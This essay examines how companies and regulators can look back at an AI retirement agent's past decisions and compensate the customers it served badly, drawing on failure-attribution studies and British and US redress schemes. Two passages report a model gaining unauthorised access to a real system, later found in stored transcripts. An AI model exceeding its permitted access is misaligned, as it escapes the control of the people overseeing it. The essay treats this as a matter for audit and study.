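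In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a test of finding the decisive error in a failure, using 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer research questions. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts took a total of 84 hours to label 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The researchers then tested language models on finding the same errors.

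| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Same test in 2026, automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Same test in 2026, hand-built system | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) reported the 2026 scores on Zhang's test in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method maps how each agent's work fed into the next, then follows an error back to its origin. It has to infer this map because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

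Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a separate test from 220 failures and recorded both the inputs and outputs of each agent. With only the outputs, the same method found the faulty step 17 per cent of the time. Full records raised this to 30 per cent, and rerunning the system added only three more percentage points. A company with a limited budget should therefore pay for complete logs before preserving models. These scores also assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task, which nobody reviewing a pension plan would know.

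The two tests can also assign the same failure to different agents. If one agent's forecast is wrong and the checking agent misses the error, the forecasting agent is at fault under Zhang's definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, provided it was responsible for catching such errors and could still have put things right. This is a disagreement about responsibility, which a contract or a court has to settle. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for the ambiguity by scoring attribution methods against several experts' views.

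Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job. A method that always blamed the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data, which casts doubt on high attribution scores reported elsewhere. A family's agent that never mentioned a state benefit failed in the same way, since no single action was wrong.

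### When only the log survives

For most slow harms, the original model will probably be gone, or its provider will be unwilling to run it. A newer model is a poor substitute because it can't show what the old one would have done, and its training data may cover later market years that nobody could have foreseen when the agent wrote the plan.

Investigators can still find misconduct in the log without replaying the decision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched stored transcripts and found that, months earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system.

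With many customers, a reviewer can also approximate replay by comparing people whose records differ in one important way. If some customers asked for more income early in retirement and otherwise similar ones did not, and the agent gave both groups the same withdrawals, the request made little difference. This is weaker than replay because the groups may differ in ways the log doesn't show. It also can't isolate the effect of a fact that never varied, such as the 5.5 per cent forecast if every plan used it.

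However, the reviewer doesn't need to isolate it to judge the advice, because the log holds everything needed to recalculate the woman's plan at a lower return.

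## Lookback reviews

A lookback review is a company's search for the customers its agent served badly. Recalculating one woman's plan takes a few minutes, but after seven years the retirement-income agent has 140,000 customers. The company has to find the roughly 11,200 whom the agent served badly, and most of them think nothing is wrong.

The British review of interest rate hedging products shows the usual steps. Banks sold these contracts to small businesses alongside loans. The most common kind was a swap, in which the business in effect exchanged a variable interest rate for a fixed one. When rates fell sharply in 2008, thousands of businesses had to either keep paying far more than the market rate or pay a large fee, called a break cost, to end the contract. *Lessons Learned Review* (Swift, 2021), a barrister's report for the FCA's non-executive directors, describes what followed.

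1. Something triggers the review. The FSA knew of concerns by March 2010 but by its own account had not "joined the dots" until 2012, when public and political pressure was growing.
2. The organisers define the affected population. Here it was about 30,000 sales between 2001 and 2011.
3. They write down the standard for judging each file. The FSA and the banks agreed nine sales standards, one of which required clear disclosure of any break cost before the customer signed.
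4. Reviewers try the standard on a sample. Each bank tested between 10 and 50 sales.
5. If the sample is bad enough, they extend the review to the whole population.
6. The firm contacts customers, tells them the result and makes any offer.
7. Someone independent checks the work. In this review, an outside expert had to approve or reject each bank's provisional decision.

In Britain, the outside expert is usually appointed under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets the FCA require a review by a "skilled person", typically a consultancy, accountancy or law firm. The FCA sets the scope, and the firm under review normally pays. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, either the FCA hires the expert directly or the firm under review proposes one for the FCA's approval.

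Firms usually choose the expert who reviews them. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* counts 31 reviews commissioned that year, and the firm appointed the expert in 26 of them. The 19 reviews completed in the year cost an average of £2.5 million. Few of the 31 were likely to be lookback reviews of sales, since 12 concerned financial crime and only three concerned conduct of business.

An expert whom a bank pays for a review, and may hire again, has a reason to be lenient. The FCA's approval and a clear written standard offer some protection. In the hedging review, the banks' own experts still oversaw a pilot that found breaches in over 90 per cent of cases.

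### What a sample can show

A sample can establish how common a problem is without finding most of the people it affects. If a share *p* of all decisions is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all clean is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

If about 1 per cent of decisions are bad, a reviewer who reads 300 random files has a 5 per cent chance of finding no bad ones. So a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 files can be fairly confident that no more than 1 per cent of decisions are bad. Among 100,000 customers, that could still mean 1,000 victims.

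Small samples are much better at exposing a large problem. In early 2012 the FSA assumed that banks had mis-sold about 5 per cent of hedging products. Towler reports in *FSA confirms full interest rate swap mis-selling review* that the FSA then examined 173 sales in a pilot. At 5 per cent, about nine of them would have been mis-sold, but at the rate the pilot found, more than 155 were. That sample was large enough to show that the FSA's assumption was wrong.

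Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 decisions are bad, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones.

| | Bad decisions | Good decisions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 5,000 | 95,000 | |
| Flagged by one reviewer | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| Flagged again by a second reviewer | 3,200 | 238 | 93% |

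If the company compensated everyone the first reviewer flagged, most recipients would be people it had treated properly. A second review of the flagged files would nearly solve that problem, but it would raise the number of victims who get nothing from 1,000 to 1,800. The second review works this well only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, and two people with the same training and checklist may well misread the same files.

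How best to use a second reviewer depends on how common bad decisions are. If 90 per cent of the decisions were bad, as in the hedging pilot, over 99 per cent of the first reviewer's flags would be right. But the first reviewer would also have cleared 18,000 bad decisions, so the second should spend their time on the decisions the first cleared.

The share of files that reviewers flag is a poor estimate of the share that are bad. In the example, reviewers flag 8.75 per cent of files, but only 5 per cent are bad. The organisers can correct for this if they know how often reviewers err, which they can measure by slipping in files that a panel of experts has already judged.

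### The US foreclosure review

In September 2010, allegations surfaced that several American mortgage servicers had signed foreclosure documents improperly. Servicers collect mortgage payments and, when borrowers fall behind, start the process of taking their homes. Some staff had been signing papers without checking them. In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. Two more servicers later received similar orders.

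The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the review while it was under way. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) puts the number of eligible borrowers at about 4.3 million. Consultants selected roughly 300,000 files, and borrowers could also ask for a review. According to the Federal Reserve, one of the regulators in charge, a contractor began mailing letters to borrowers in November 2011. By the end of 2012, borrowers had made more than 510,000 requests, or about one for every eight people eligible. GAO had warned that the early letters might be too complex for many people to understand and gave too little detail about what a borrower might receive.

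One file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review took up to 50 hours. The regulators wanted similar borrowers to get similar results, but the consultants worked in very different ways. One had about 2,600 test questions and another had 16,000.

The reviews also differed in how files were sampled. The regulators told consultants what precision and confidence to aim for but not what error rate to expect, which affects how many files they need. In eight of the 14 reviews, the consultants assumed few or no errors; in three they assumed an error rate of 3 per cent, and in three 10 per cent. Some consultants therefore read about 100 files in each category of loan, while others read about 370. One planned to investigate further after a single error, and another only after five.

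Both rules are defensible ways of testing whether the error rate is below 3 per cent, but they can lead to different results. Suppose the true error rate in a category is 1 per cent. A consultant who reads 100 files and acts on one error has a 63 per cent chance of investigating further. One who reads 370 files and acts only after finding five errors has a 31 per cent chance. A wrongly treated borrower's prospects would therefore have depended partly on which consultant the servicer had hired.

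The regulators replied that servicers had different borrowers and data systems, so no single method would fit them all. That explains some of the variation, but the regulators could still have specified an error rate. They were right to require consultants to read every file in a few high-risk groups, such as members of the armed forces with special legal protection, because a random sample of all borrowers might have contained hardly any from these groups.

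By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion and expected to need at least $2 billion more, according to the GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). The combined $3.7 billion comes to about $4,600 for each of the 800,000 files. By December they had finished about 14 per cent of the files at the servicers that settled first. They had found financial harm in 6.5 per cent of completed reviews, and one regulator estimated on that basis that borrowers would receive $1.2 billion, less than the consultants had already charged.

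The 6.5 per cent figure was unreliable. The rate ranged from zero to 23.9 per cent between servicers, and nobody could tell how much of this variation reflected the servicers' conduct. Some consultants had started with borrowers' requests and others with sampled files, so the cases they reviewed were not comparable.

Starting in January 2013, the regulators ended the review for 15 of the 16 servicers. These servicers agreed instead to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900 each. Nearly all the servicers set payments by category, based on facts such as whether the borrower was bankrupt or had asked for a loan modification. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000, and borrowers did not have to prove an error.

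GAO tested the total against other assumptions and found it generally reasonable. Even if every servicer had been as bad as the worst one, the estimated compensation would have been $3.7 billion. Most eligible borrowers had received their payments by the end of 2013, when the review might still have been running.

Flat payments also reached people whom a reviewer would have missed, but a family wrongly put out of its home could receive the same amount as a family in its category whose foreclosure was proper. Given the costs, the regulators were probably right to stop the reviews. They could have discovered those costs far more cheaply by testing a few hundred files first, as the FSA did with hedging products.

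### The hedging review and the customers it left out

The British review was completed, and it paid far more to each compensated customer than the American one. Banks paid £2.2 billion, mostly between 2013 and 2016, on about 14,000 accepted offers, or roughly £157,000 each. In its reply to the Swift report, the FCA (2021) says that about 80 per cent of the sales that went through the full review led to an offer, and that customers accepted about 95 per cent of those offers. The National Audit Office reported that the independent reviewers' bill was £300 million. That is roughly £1 for every £7 of redress, whereas the American consultants had charged more than the expected compensation with most of the work still to do.

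Swift concluded that the scheme was broadly fair to the customers it covered, and that most of them probably did better than they would have by any other route. But banks excluded 10,577 of the 30,784 sales within the period because they classed the customers as "sophisticated".

The FSA originally proposed reviewing sales to all businesses its rules classed as private or retail customers. It narrowed the scheme in June 2012 after the largest banks objected. A business now counted as sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. Swift found no explanation in the FSA's records for why it agreed to the change.

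In January 2013 the FSA narrowed the scheme again by excluding businesses whose hedging contracts, combined with those of other companies in the same group, covered more than £10 million of debt. According to minutes, the changes would cut the number of Lloyds sales in the review from about 10,000 to 4,500, but the FSA had no comparable analysis for the whole market. One employee later heard that colleagues had adjusted the thresholds in a spreadsheet until the result "felt about right".

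The test also let a bank exclude a small business by showing that the business had understood the product, but it didn't let a large business qualify by showing that it hadn't. Some breaches had nothing to do with the customer's understanding. If a bank insisted on a hedge that lasted longer than the loan, this harmed an expert customer as much as a novice.

The FCA admits to poor record keeping and a lack of transparency, but it defends the exclusions. The FSA wanted to get money quickly to the businesses least able to cope, and the banks might not have agreed to any scheme if it had insisted on including everyone. This is a fair reason for dealing with small businesses first, but it doesn't explain why nobody reviewed the other 10,577 sales afterwards. Swift called the scheme an inadequate response for those customers, but the FCA decided not to require further redress.

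Customers inside the scheme could not appeal to anyone independent if they thought the bank and its expert had got a decision wrong, and they generally had little contact with the experts. Results varied enough between banks that Swift could not conclude that customers of different banks had been treated consistently. The FSA had expected the review to take six to twelve months, but it took the banks until autumn 2015 to largely finish making offers. The FSA also kept the detailed terms confidential, so customers could not read the rules used to decide their cases until 2015.

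By 2014, banks had paid out less than 40 per cent of the £4 billion they had set aside (Jones, 2021). The narrower scope may be part of the reason, but delays in making offers must also have held the figure down.

The Swift report was also a lookback, and it had the same problem of independence. The FCA commissioned it, supplied about a million documents and saw drafts before publication. Credit Strategy's *Report into interest rate swaps scandal watered down after FCA pressure*, citing The Times, says that a draft found the FCA had breached its "regulatory mandate" and that this finding was removed after the FCA objected. British inquiries routinely let the people they criticise respond before publication, which helps correct errors. A published list of the changes made at that stage would let readers judge whether those responses had also softened the conclusions.

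### Judging old decisions fairly

Reviewers have to apply the rules in force on the day of each decision, which takes some care when the decisions span ten years. The FSA replaced its conduct rules on 1 November 2007, so identical paperwork from two banks could fall under different rulebooks if one sale took place in October and the other in November.

Reviewers find it hard to ignore what they know about the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people thought the ending had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

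Hindsight bias is large enough to change verdicts. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. A second group saw the same evidence but also learned that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

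Knowing the outcome of a decision also affects how professionals judge it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Some saw a version in which the injury was temporary, and others saw an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A reviewer who reads a pension file knowing that the customer has run out of money is doing much the same job as those anaesthetists.

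Since instructions help so little, it is better to hide the outcome from the reviewer. One team can judge the decision from the original file while another works out the loss. Hiding the outcome also helps when it was good, because a reviewer who knew that a steelworker's fund had done well might be too forgiving of the advice to transfer.

Nobody could have hidden the outcome from the hedging reviewers, because everyone knew that interest rates had collapsed. The written standards helped somewhat, because a reviewer didn't need a view about where rates should have gone to check whether the bank had explained the break cost. Swift also judged the regulator by a stated standard, that of an "experienced, skilled and efficient regulator" with the evidence available at the time.

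### The standard of the time for an AI agent

A reviewer in 2038 may have no benchmark for judging an AI retirement-income agent that began work in 2028, when there was no established profession of such agents and no body of good practice for deploying them.

The obvious substitute is the standard of a competent human adviser of the period. That standard works well for the £14,000 plan, since an adviser in 2028 would have known that 5.5 per cent a year above inflation was optimistic. It also fits the High Court's reasoning on payment protection insurance, which was that a firm always had to follow the regulator's broad principles as well as any detailed rules. By that reasoning, a new technology would not excuse a firm from treating its customers fairly.

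But the standard for a human adviser may be too low for an agent. An adviser might have tested the plan against three possible returns, while an agent could have tested it against thousands in a few seconds.

Reviewers could also compare the agent with those other firms used at the time. This comparison is weak if all the agents ran on the same model, and common practice can itself be careless. In the American *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, although carrying them was not yet standard practice.

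A better test is what the deployer knew or could easily have found out. If the model provider had published a warning about long-range forecasts, or a day's testing would have exposed the fault, the deployer should have acted. If researchers discovered that kind of fault only in 2033, the deployer may have been unlucky with the plans it made in 2028, but it would have no excuse for leaving them unchanged in 2034.

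The deployer could remove much of the doubt by writing the standard before launch and filing a dated copy with an auditor. The standard would list which returns a plan must survive and which questions the agent must ask. Reviewers would later have a standard written before anyone knew the outcome. The deployer might set it too low, so a regulator would need to be able to reject it.

### Running a lookback on an AI agent

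An agent's decisions should be easier to re-examine than those of hundreds of separate advisers. The American servicers stored their records in different ways, but a deployer can keep one log in one format. If version 3 of the forecast was faulty, a search will list every plan that used it, without a reviewer having to interpret 2,000 pages first.

Australia has looked back at past decisions made with an automated system much simpler than an AI agent. Its Robodebt scheme estimated what welfare recipients owed by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. After the government accepted that this method was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on income averaging. In May 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 of these debts, worth A$721 million.

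With an agent, a search of that kind finds the people who might be victims. Someone still has to judge each case, because the same forecast may not harm a customer who has a second pension or who ignored the plan and withdrew less. Software can do much of that reading. Swift's team used search terms to cut its million documents to a manageable number, but a language model could have read them all. It could also answer the same questions about every file, which the 14 American reviews never managed. Anthropic searched stored transcripts and found a model's unauthorised access months after it happened, which suggests that the approach can work outside finance.

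Frequent updates make the search harder when nobody yet knows what the fault is. An agent that changes every two months goes through 42 versions in seven years. Suppose only one version was faulty, and it served 8 per cent of its 3,300 or so new customers badly. A random sample of 300 files from the whole period has a better than even chance of including none of those roughly 270 people. To search each version adequately, the company would have to take 300 files from each, or 12,600 in all. Reviewing that many would be a huge job for people, but software could do it easily.

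The most serious risk is that the reviewing model has the same fault as the agent. People on a team make partly different mistakes, because one is tired and another misunderstands a rule. But if the agent failed to ask some customers about debts, the reviewing model might miss every one of those cases because it would also have left out the question. A second reading by the same model would then add very little, and the 93 per cent in the earlier table would be much too high. A model from another provider is a better second reader, though it may have been trained on much the same data.

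People should therefore check a random sample of the files that the software has passed. In the earlier example, the first reviewer clears 91,250 files, of which 1,000 are bad. If experts read 300 of the cleared files and make no mistakes, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one bad file. They can then work out what the software missed and search all the files for it.

The company can also test the reviewing model for hindsight bias by repeating Caplan's experiment. It would give the model the same file twice, once with a customer who ran out of money and once with a customer who did well, and see whether the verdict changed. Removing the outcome from the file may not be enough to prevent the bias, because a model trained in 2038 has probably learned how markets moved after 2028.

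A deployer that chooses its own reviewing model has the same conflict of interest as a bank choosing its expert. It could try several models and pick the one that flagged the fewest plans. The FCA could prevent this by approving the model, as it now approves skilled persons, and by testing it on files the deployer has never seen.

Software will do little to make customers respond. Only about one in eight American borrowers asked for a review, and the retirement-income agent's victims would have even less reason to reply, since many still have most of their savings. The company should review each victim's case before writing to them, and say in the first line of the letter how much they need to reduce their withdrawals.

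## Redress schemes

A lookback review gives the pension company a list of people its retirement-income agent served badly. The company still has to work out how much to pay each of them and whether they have to ask for it. Redress schemes have four main designs, and some schemes combine them.

| Design | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint by complaint | Each customer complains, the firm decides, and an ombudsman settles disputes | Victims know they have lost something, and firms judge themselves fairly |
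| Scheme for a whole class | A regulator writes common rules and firms apply them to everyone covered | Cases are similar enough for one set of rules |
| Automatic payment | The firm works out what it owes and pays without waiting for a claim | The firm's records identify the victims and their losses |
| Flat sums | Everyone in a category gets the same amount | Measuring each loss would cost more than it is worth |

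The American foreclosure settlement, with its set payments by category, combined the last two.

In Britain, section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA write redress rules for a whole class of customers. It can do so where firms may have broken requirements widely or regularly and customers may have suffered losses that a court could remedy. The banks accused the FSA of bypassing this procedure over PPI. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA consults on motor finance compensation scheme*, the motor finance scheme is only the third industry-wide scheme under section 404, after those for the Arch Cru investment funds and British Steel.

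Section 404 applies to financial firms, so it probably wouldn't reach a technology company that had only supplied an agent's model. The deployer would have to pay customers and then try to recover some of the money from the model provider. Similarly, in the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2025), the consultation that preceded the final rules, lenders pay customers and may seek contributions from the brokers who arranged the loans.

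### What PPI customers got back

PPI redress ran mainly complaint by complaint. A firm that had mis-sold a policy returned what the customer had paid for it, normally with 8 per cent simple interest a year. Simple interest doesn't itself earn interest. A customer who had paid £3,000 ten years earlier would get

*£3,000 + (£3,000 × 0.08 × 10) = £5,400*.

Someone who had paid the £3,000 in equal monthly premiums over those ten years would get about £4,200, because the firm had held each pound for only five years on average. Savings accounts paid far less than 8 per cent for most of the 2010s, so a firm had little to gain from delaying payment.

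A complaint that failed on mis-selling could still succeed on undisclosed commission. In the *Plevin* case in 2014, the Supreme Court held that a lender had made its relationship with a customer unfair by not telling her that commission made up about 72 per cent of her premium. The court didn't say how much commission was too much. The FCA set the threshold at 50 per cent and told firms to return anything above it. On the £3,000 policy, a 70 per cent commission would be £2,100, which is £600 above the £1,500 threshold. The customer would get back that £600, or £1,080 with ten years' interest.

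The two sums differ so much because the firm makes different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. After a mis-sale, it assumes that the customer would have had no policy. After a failure to disclose commission, it assumes in effect that she would have had the same policy at a lower price.

The FCA found that between July 2018 and November 2019, firms upheld 71 per cent of the complaints they assessed for mis-selling and 54 per cent of those they assessed for commission. Among complainants who had held a policy, 87 per cent won on one ground or the other. Redress averaged around £2,000 for a mis-sale and £740 for commission.

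Firms had handled complaints much less fairly earlier on. The FCA's *TR13/7*, a review of how 18 medium-sized firms handled PPI complaints, found significant problems at 12 of them. In 2015 the FCA fined three Lloyds companies £117 million for unfair complaint handling. Their complaint handlers had worked from guidance to assume that Lloyds' sales processes were compliant unless told otherwise. A company that used an AI model to assess complaints about its agent could make the same mistake by adding one line to the model's instructions.

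By 2018-19 the Financial Ombudsman Service was upholding only 21 per cent of the PPI complaints that reached it, and the figure later fell to 17 per cent. The FCA took this as a sign that firms had improved, although a rise in weak complaints would also have lowered the figure.

Lenders rejected over 99 per cent of the motor finance complaints they considered, according to the FCA's 2025 consultation, which also estimated that 44 per cent of all agreements since 2007 were unfair. Some of the gap is explained by the law being unsettled at the time, but customers who accepted the lender's answer would have had no way of knowing it was unsettled.

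### Opt-in, opt-out and who replies

Whether a redress scheme is opt-in or opt-out can matter more than its formula for compensation. People get nothing from an opt-in scheme unless they respond, while an opt-out scheme includes them unless they refuse.

| What people had to do | Where | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Complain on their own initiative | British Steel, by March 2022 | 25% |
| Ask for a review after getting a letter | US foreclosures | About 12% |
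| File a claim | US class actions | 9% in the median case |
| Accept a firm's offer | UK hedging products | About 95% |
| Leave a class that already included them | US class actions | Under 1% |

The figure for filing claims comes from a 2019 US Federal Trade Commission study of class-action settlements. Larger settlements had lower claim rates, and weighting by the number of people notified lowers the overall rate to 4 per cent. The figure for opting out comes from a 2004 study by the law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller.

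The hedging customers are not directly comparable to class action members, because they were businesses with an average of £157,000 at stake, whereas many class actions pay a few dollars. But even among class actions, very few people opt out and very few file a claim, so most people evidently do whatever takes no effort. Failing to respond is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't want the money.

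Opt-in schemes have some advantages. A firm whose address for a customer is fifteen years old can confirm that it is paying the right person, and a customer who might do better in court doesn't lose that chance by ignoring a letter. But opt-in also gives the firm a reason to write letters that customers will ignore, since it saves money each time one goes unanswered. One compromise is to pay everyone automatically and let them claim more if they think the sum is too low. Firms would probably resist this, because they want a scheme largely so that they can settle claims for good.

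### The motor finance scheme

Britain's current large case concerns car loans. Dealers often acted as brokers, and lenders paid them commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. A customer who repaid the loan without trouble had no reason to suspect that a cheaper one had been available.

On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Johnson* case that a lender had treated a borrower unfairly. The lender had paid the broker a high commission and had not properly disclosed the commission or its commercial tie with the broker. The court awarded the borrower the commission plus interest. The FCA proposed a redress scheme that October and established the final version, set out in FCA (2026), on 30 March 2026.

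| | Proposal, October 2025 | Final rules, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible agreements | 14.2 million | 12.1 million |
| Expected take-up | 85% | 75% |
| Expected redress | £8.2bn | £7.5bn |
| Other costs to firms | £2.8bn | £1.6bn |
| Total cost | £11bn | £9.1bn |
| Average redress per agreement | £695 | £829 |

The scheme covers agreements made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. To qualify, a customer must have been unaware of at least one of three things: a discretionary commission arrangement, a commission of at least 39 per cent of the cost of credit and 10 per cent of the loan, or a tie that gave the lender exclusivity or first refusal. Exceptions include one for very small commissions.

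About 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble *Johnson* get all the commission back with interest. Everyone else gets the average of the commission and an estimated loss, plus interest, though a cap reduces the payment in about one case in three. To estimate the loss, the FCA compared loans with discretionary commission to loans with flat fees. It concluded that the interest rate should have been 17 per cent lower, so a customer who paid 10 per cent should have paid 8.3. On a four-year loan of £10,000, the lower rate would have saved roughly £357. If the commission was £650, the customer would get about £500 before interest.

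People who haven't complained must respond within six months of hearing from their lender. If take-up is 75 per cent, about three million eligible agreements will go uncompensated, and lenders will avoid paying around £2.5 billion. The 75 per cent is an estimate, much higher than the response rates in the table for people who had to ask for a review or file a claim. A letter saying that money may be due should get a higher response rate than those schemes did, but the FCA won't know how much higher until the letters go out.

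#### Missing records

Many of the records are old or incomplete. Under the 2025 proposals, a lender with no evidence of what it disclosed would have to presume that disclosure was inadequate. The FCA expected most firms to fill other gaps, for example with data from credit reference agencies. According to the law firm Geldards' *Motor Finance Redress Scheme*, the final rules also let lenders use reasonable assumptions and proxy data if they can justify them and keep an audit trail.

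The FCA had little data on loans from before April 2014. Collecting more would have delayed payments and might not have improved the estimate, so it chose a reduction of 21 per cent, about midway between 17 and 26. A 26 per cent reduction is, on average, equivalent to returning all the commission. Choosing 21 over 17 adds only £31 to the average payment for those years, which seems a reasonable amount to pay to avoid a long search through old files.

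A presumption against the firm would work well for AI agents. A company that discarded its decision log after five years would have to assume that the agent had served the customer badly, which would give it good reason to keep the log for as long as harm might take to appear. The company could rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a stored copy of the agent's instructions and forecasts, so the rule would be less harsh on a company that had deleted its log lawfully.

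#### The court challenge

Three lenders (the finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole) and the consumer organisation Consumer Voice have asked the Upper Tribunal to quash all or part of the scheme. Lenders accuse the FCA of having "worked backwards" to justify redress (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). Consumer Voice objects that the scheme pays too little (International Adviser, *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*). The FCA has asked the Tribunal to strike out Consumer Voice's challenge, alleging that the organisation and its lawyers, Courmacs Legal, were not candid about their commercial motives (Holloway, 2026, *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*).

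In July the Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, on terms the FCA and the challengers had agreed. Lenders must keep preparing but don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the Tribunal process ends. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to Wraight's *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (2026). Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty* reports that the Tribunal postponed the hearing partly to make the FCA explain its calculations.

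On 26 November the FCA announced that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it estimated the 17 per cent. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the correction should change the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10. The FCA asked Barclays to pause the full and final offers it had been making to customers. According to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026), the FCA found the errors while preparing its response to the legal challenges. An error in a common formula affects millions of payments, so there is some case for letting hostile experts examine the formula before the money is paid.

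The delay still harms customers. Someone who took out a loan in 2007 will have waited about twenty years for an answer. If the scheme is overturned and the FCA consults on a revised one, compensation could slip to 2028 or beyond, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*. The FCA may instead tell lenders to deal with complaints one by one. It acknowledges in *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme* that this would affect consumers "who may not always complain". It puts the extra cost of handling complaints without a scheme at over £6 billion.

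### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual was easy to establish for payment protection insurance (PPI), where the customer would have had no policy, and could be calculated for a pension transfer, where the customer would have stayed in the old scheme. It is harder to establish for an agent that manages someone's money for years, because each choice changes the position from which the agent makes the next.

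There are three candidates for the comparison:

- *A passive default*: what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or had followed the company's standard plan.
- *A competent adviser*: what a good human adviser would have recommended with the same information.
- *A corrected agent*: what the agent would have done on the same data without the fault.

The woman in the earlier example retired at 66 with £200,000 and withdrew £14,000 a year. Suppose her investments earn 3 per cent a year above inflation, the company discovers the fault when she is 73, and its standard plan pays out 4 per cent of the starting sum each year.

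| Comparison | Yearly withdrawal | Savings at 73 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | £14,000 | £138,700 | |
| Passive default | £8,000 | £184,700 | £46,000 |
| Competent adviser | £11,000 | £161,700 | £23,000 |
| Corrected agent, forecast of 3% | £11,000 | £161,700 | £23,000 |
| Corrected agent, forecast of 4% | £12,000 | £154,000 | £15,300 |

The passive default produces the largest gap, but only because it is a very cautious plan that she might never have accepted. The corrected agent can produce a separate answer for each of thousands of customers at little cost, but its answer depends on the correction. The company would cut the gap by a third if it chose a forecast of 4 per cent instead of 3, so somebody else should choose the forecast.

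None of these gaps is necessarily her loss, because she has also received £3,000 a year more to spend than she would have under the adviser's plan. If she had put that money into the same investments each year, it would now be worth £23,000, the amount missing from her savings. A strict financial calculation would therefore show no loss.

That result is hard to accept, because she spent the money after the agent told her that her savings should last until she was about 95. To make them last as long as they would have under the adviser's plan, she must now live on about £9,400 a year instead of £11,000. I think the company should restore the £23,000, less any of the extra money she still has. The objection is that the company would then be paying for seven years of holidays and meals that she enjoyed, and a court might well deduct some of their cost from the award. A scheme could choose a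 figure in between, as the FCA did when it averaged commission and estimated loss.

If all 11,200 victims had savings and plans like hers and had joined at an even rate over the seven years, restoring their funds would cost the company about £124 million, whereas the strict calculation would cost it nothing.

The three comparisons can also give different results for an agent that makes thousands of small choices, such as the one that moved a customer's spare cash every day and cost them £365 over ten years. The comparison with the passive default could show no loss at all, because the customer might have been worse off if the money had sat in a current account earning nothing. A human adviser would probably have picked one decent savings account and left the money there. Only the comparison with the corrected agent measures the loss caused by the fault.

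That comparison works well for spare cash because the agent's choices do not affect the interest rates on offer each day. It works less well when those choices change how the customer lives. With £11,000 a year, the woman might have taken a part-time job or moved to a smaller house, and rerunning the agent cannot establish whether she would have.

The competent adviser is the better comparison for a few large decisions, and the corrected agent is better for many small ones. If the model no longer exists and the log has too little detail for either comparison, a scheme could compare customers of the faulty version with similar customers of a sound one and pay the average difference. The FCA did something similar with the two kinds of car loan. Some people would get too much and others too little, but nobody would have to wait for a reconstruction that might never be possible.

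### What money can repair

Compensation works best for a delayed harm when the victim lost money and still has time to use what is repaid. If a hidden defect in a program has caused divorced pensioners to be underpaid, the provider can correct the program and pay the arrears. If an agent never told a family about a state benefit, its deployer can pay what they missed, but cannot undo the debts or arguments that came from being short of money.

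Redress is less straightforward when an agent failed to offer insurance. Customers who stayed healthy lost only their protection, and they saved the premiums. The deployer can pay those who fell ill the payout they missed, minus the premiums, but the money will come too late for anyone who has already lost their home. It would also come too late for the woman with the £14,000 plan if nobody found her until she was 90, after she had spent five years without savings.

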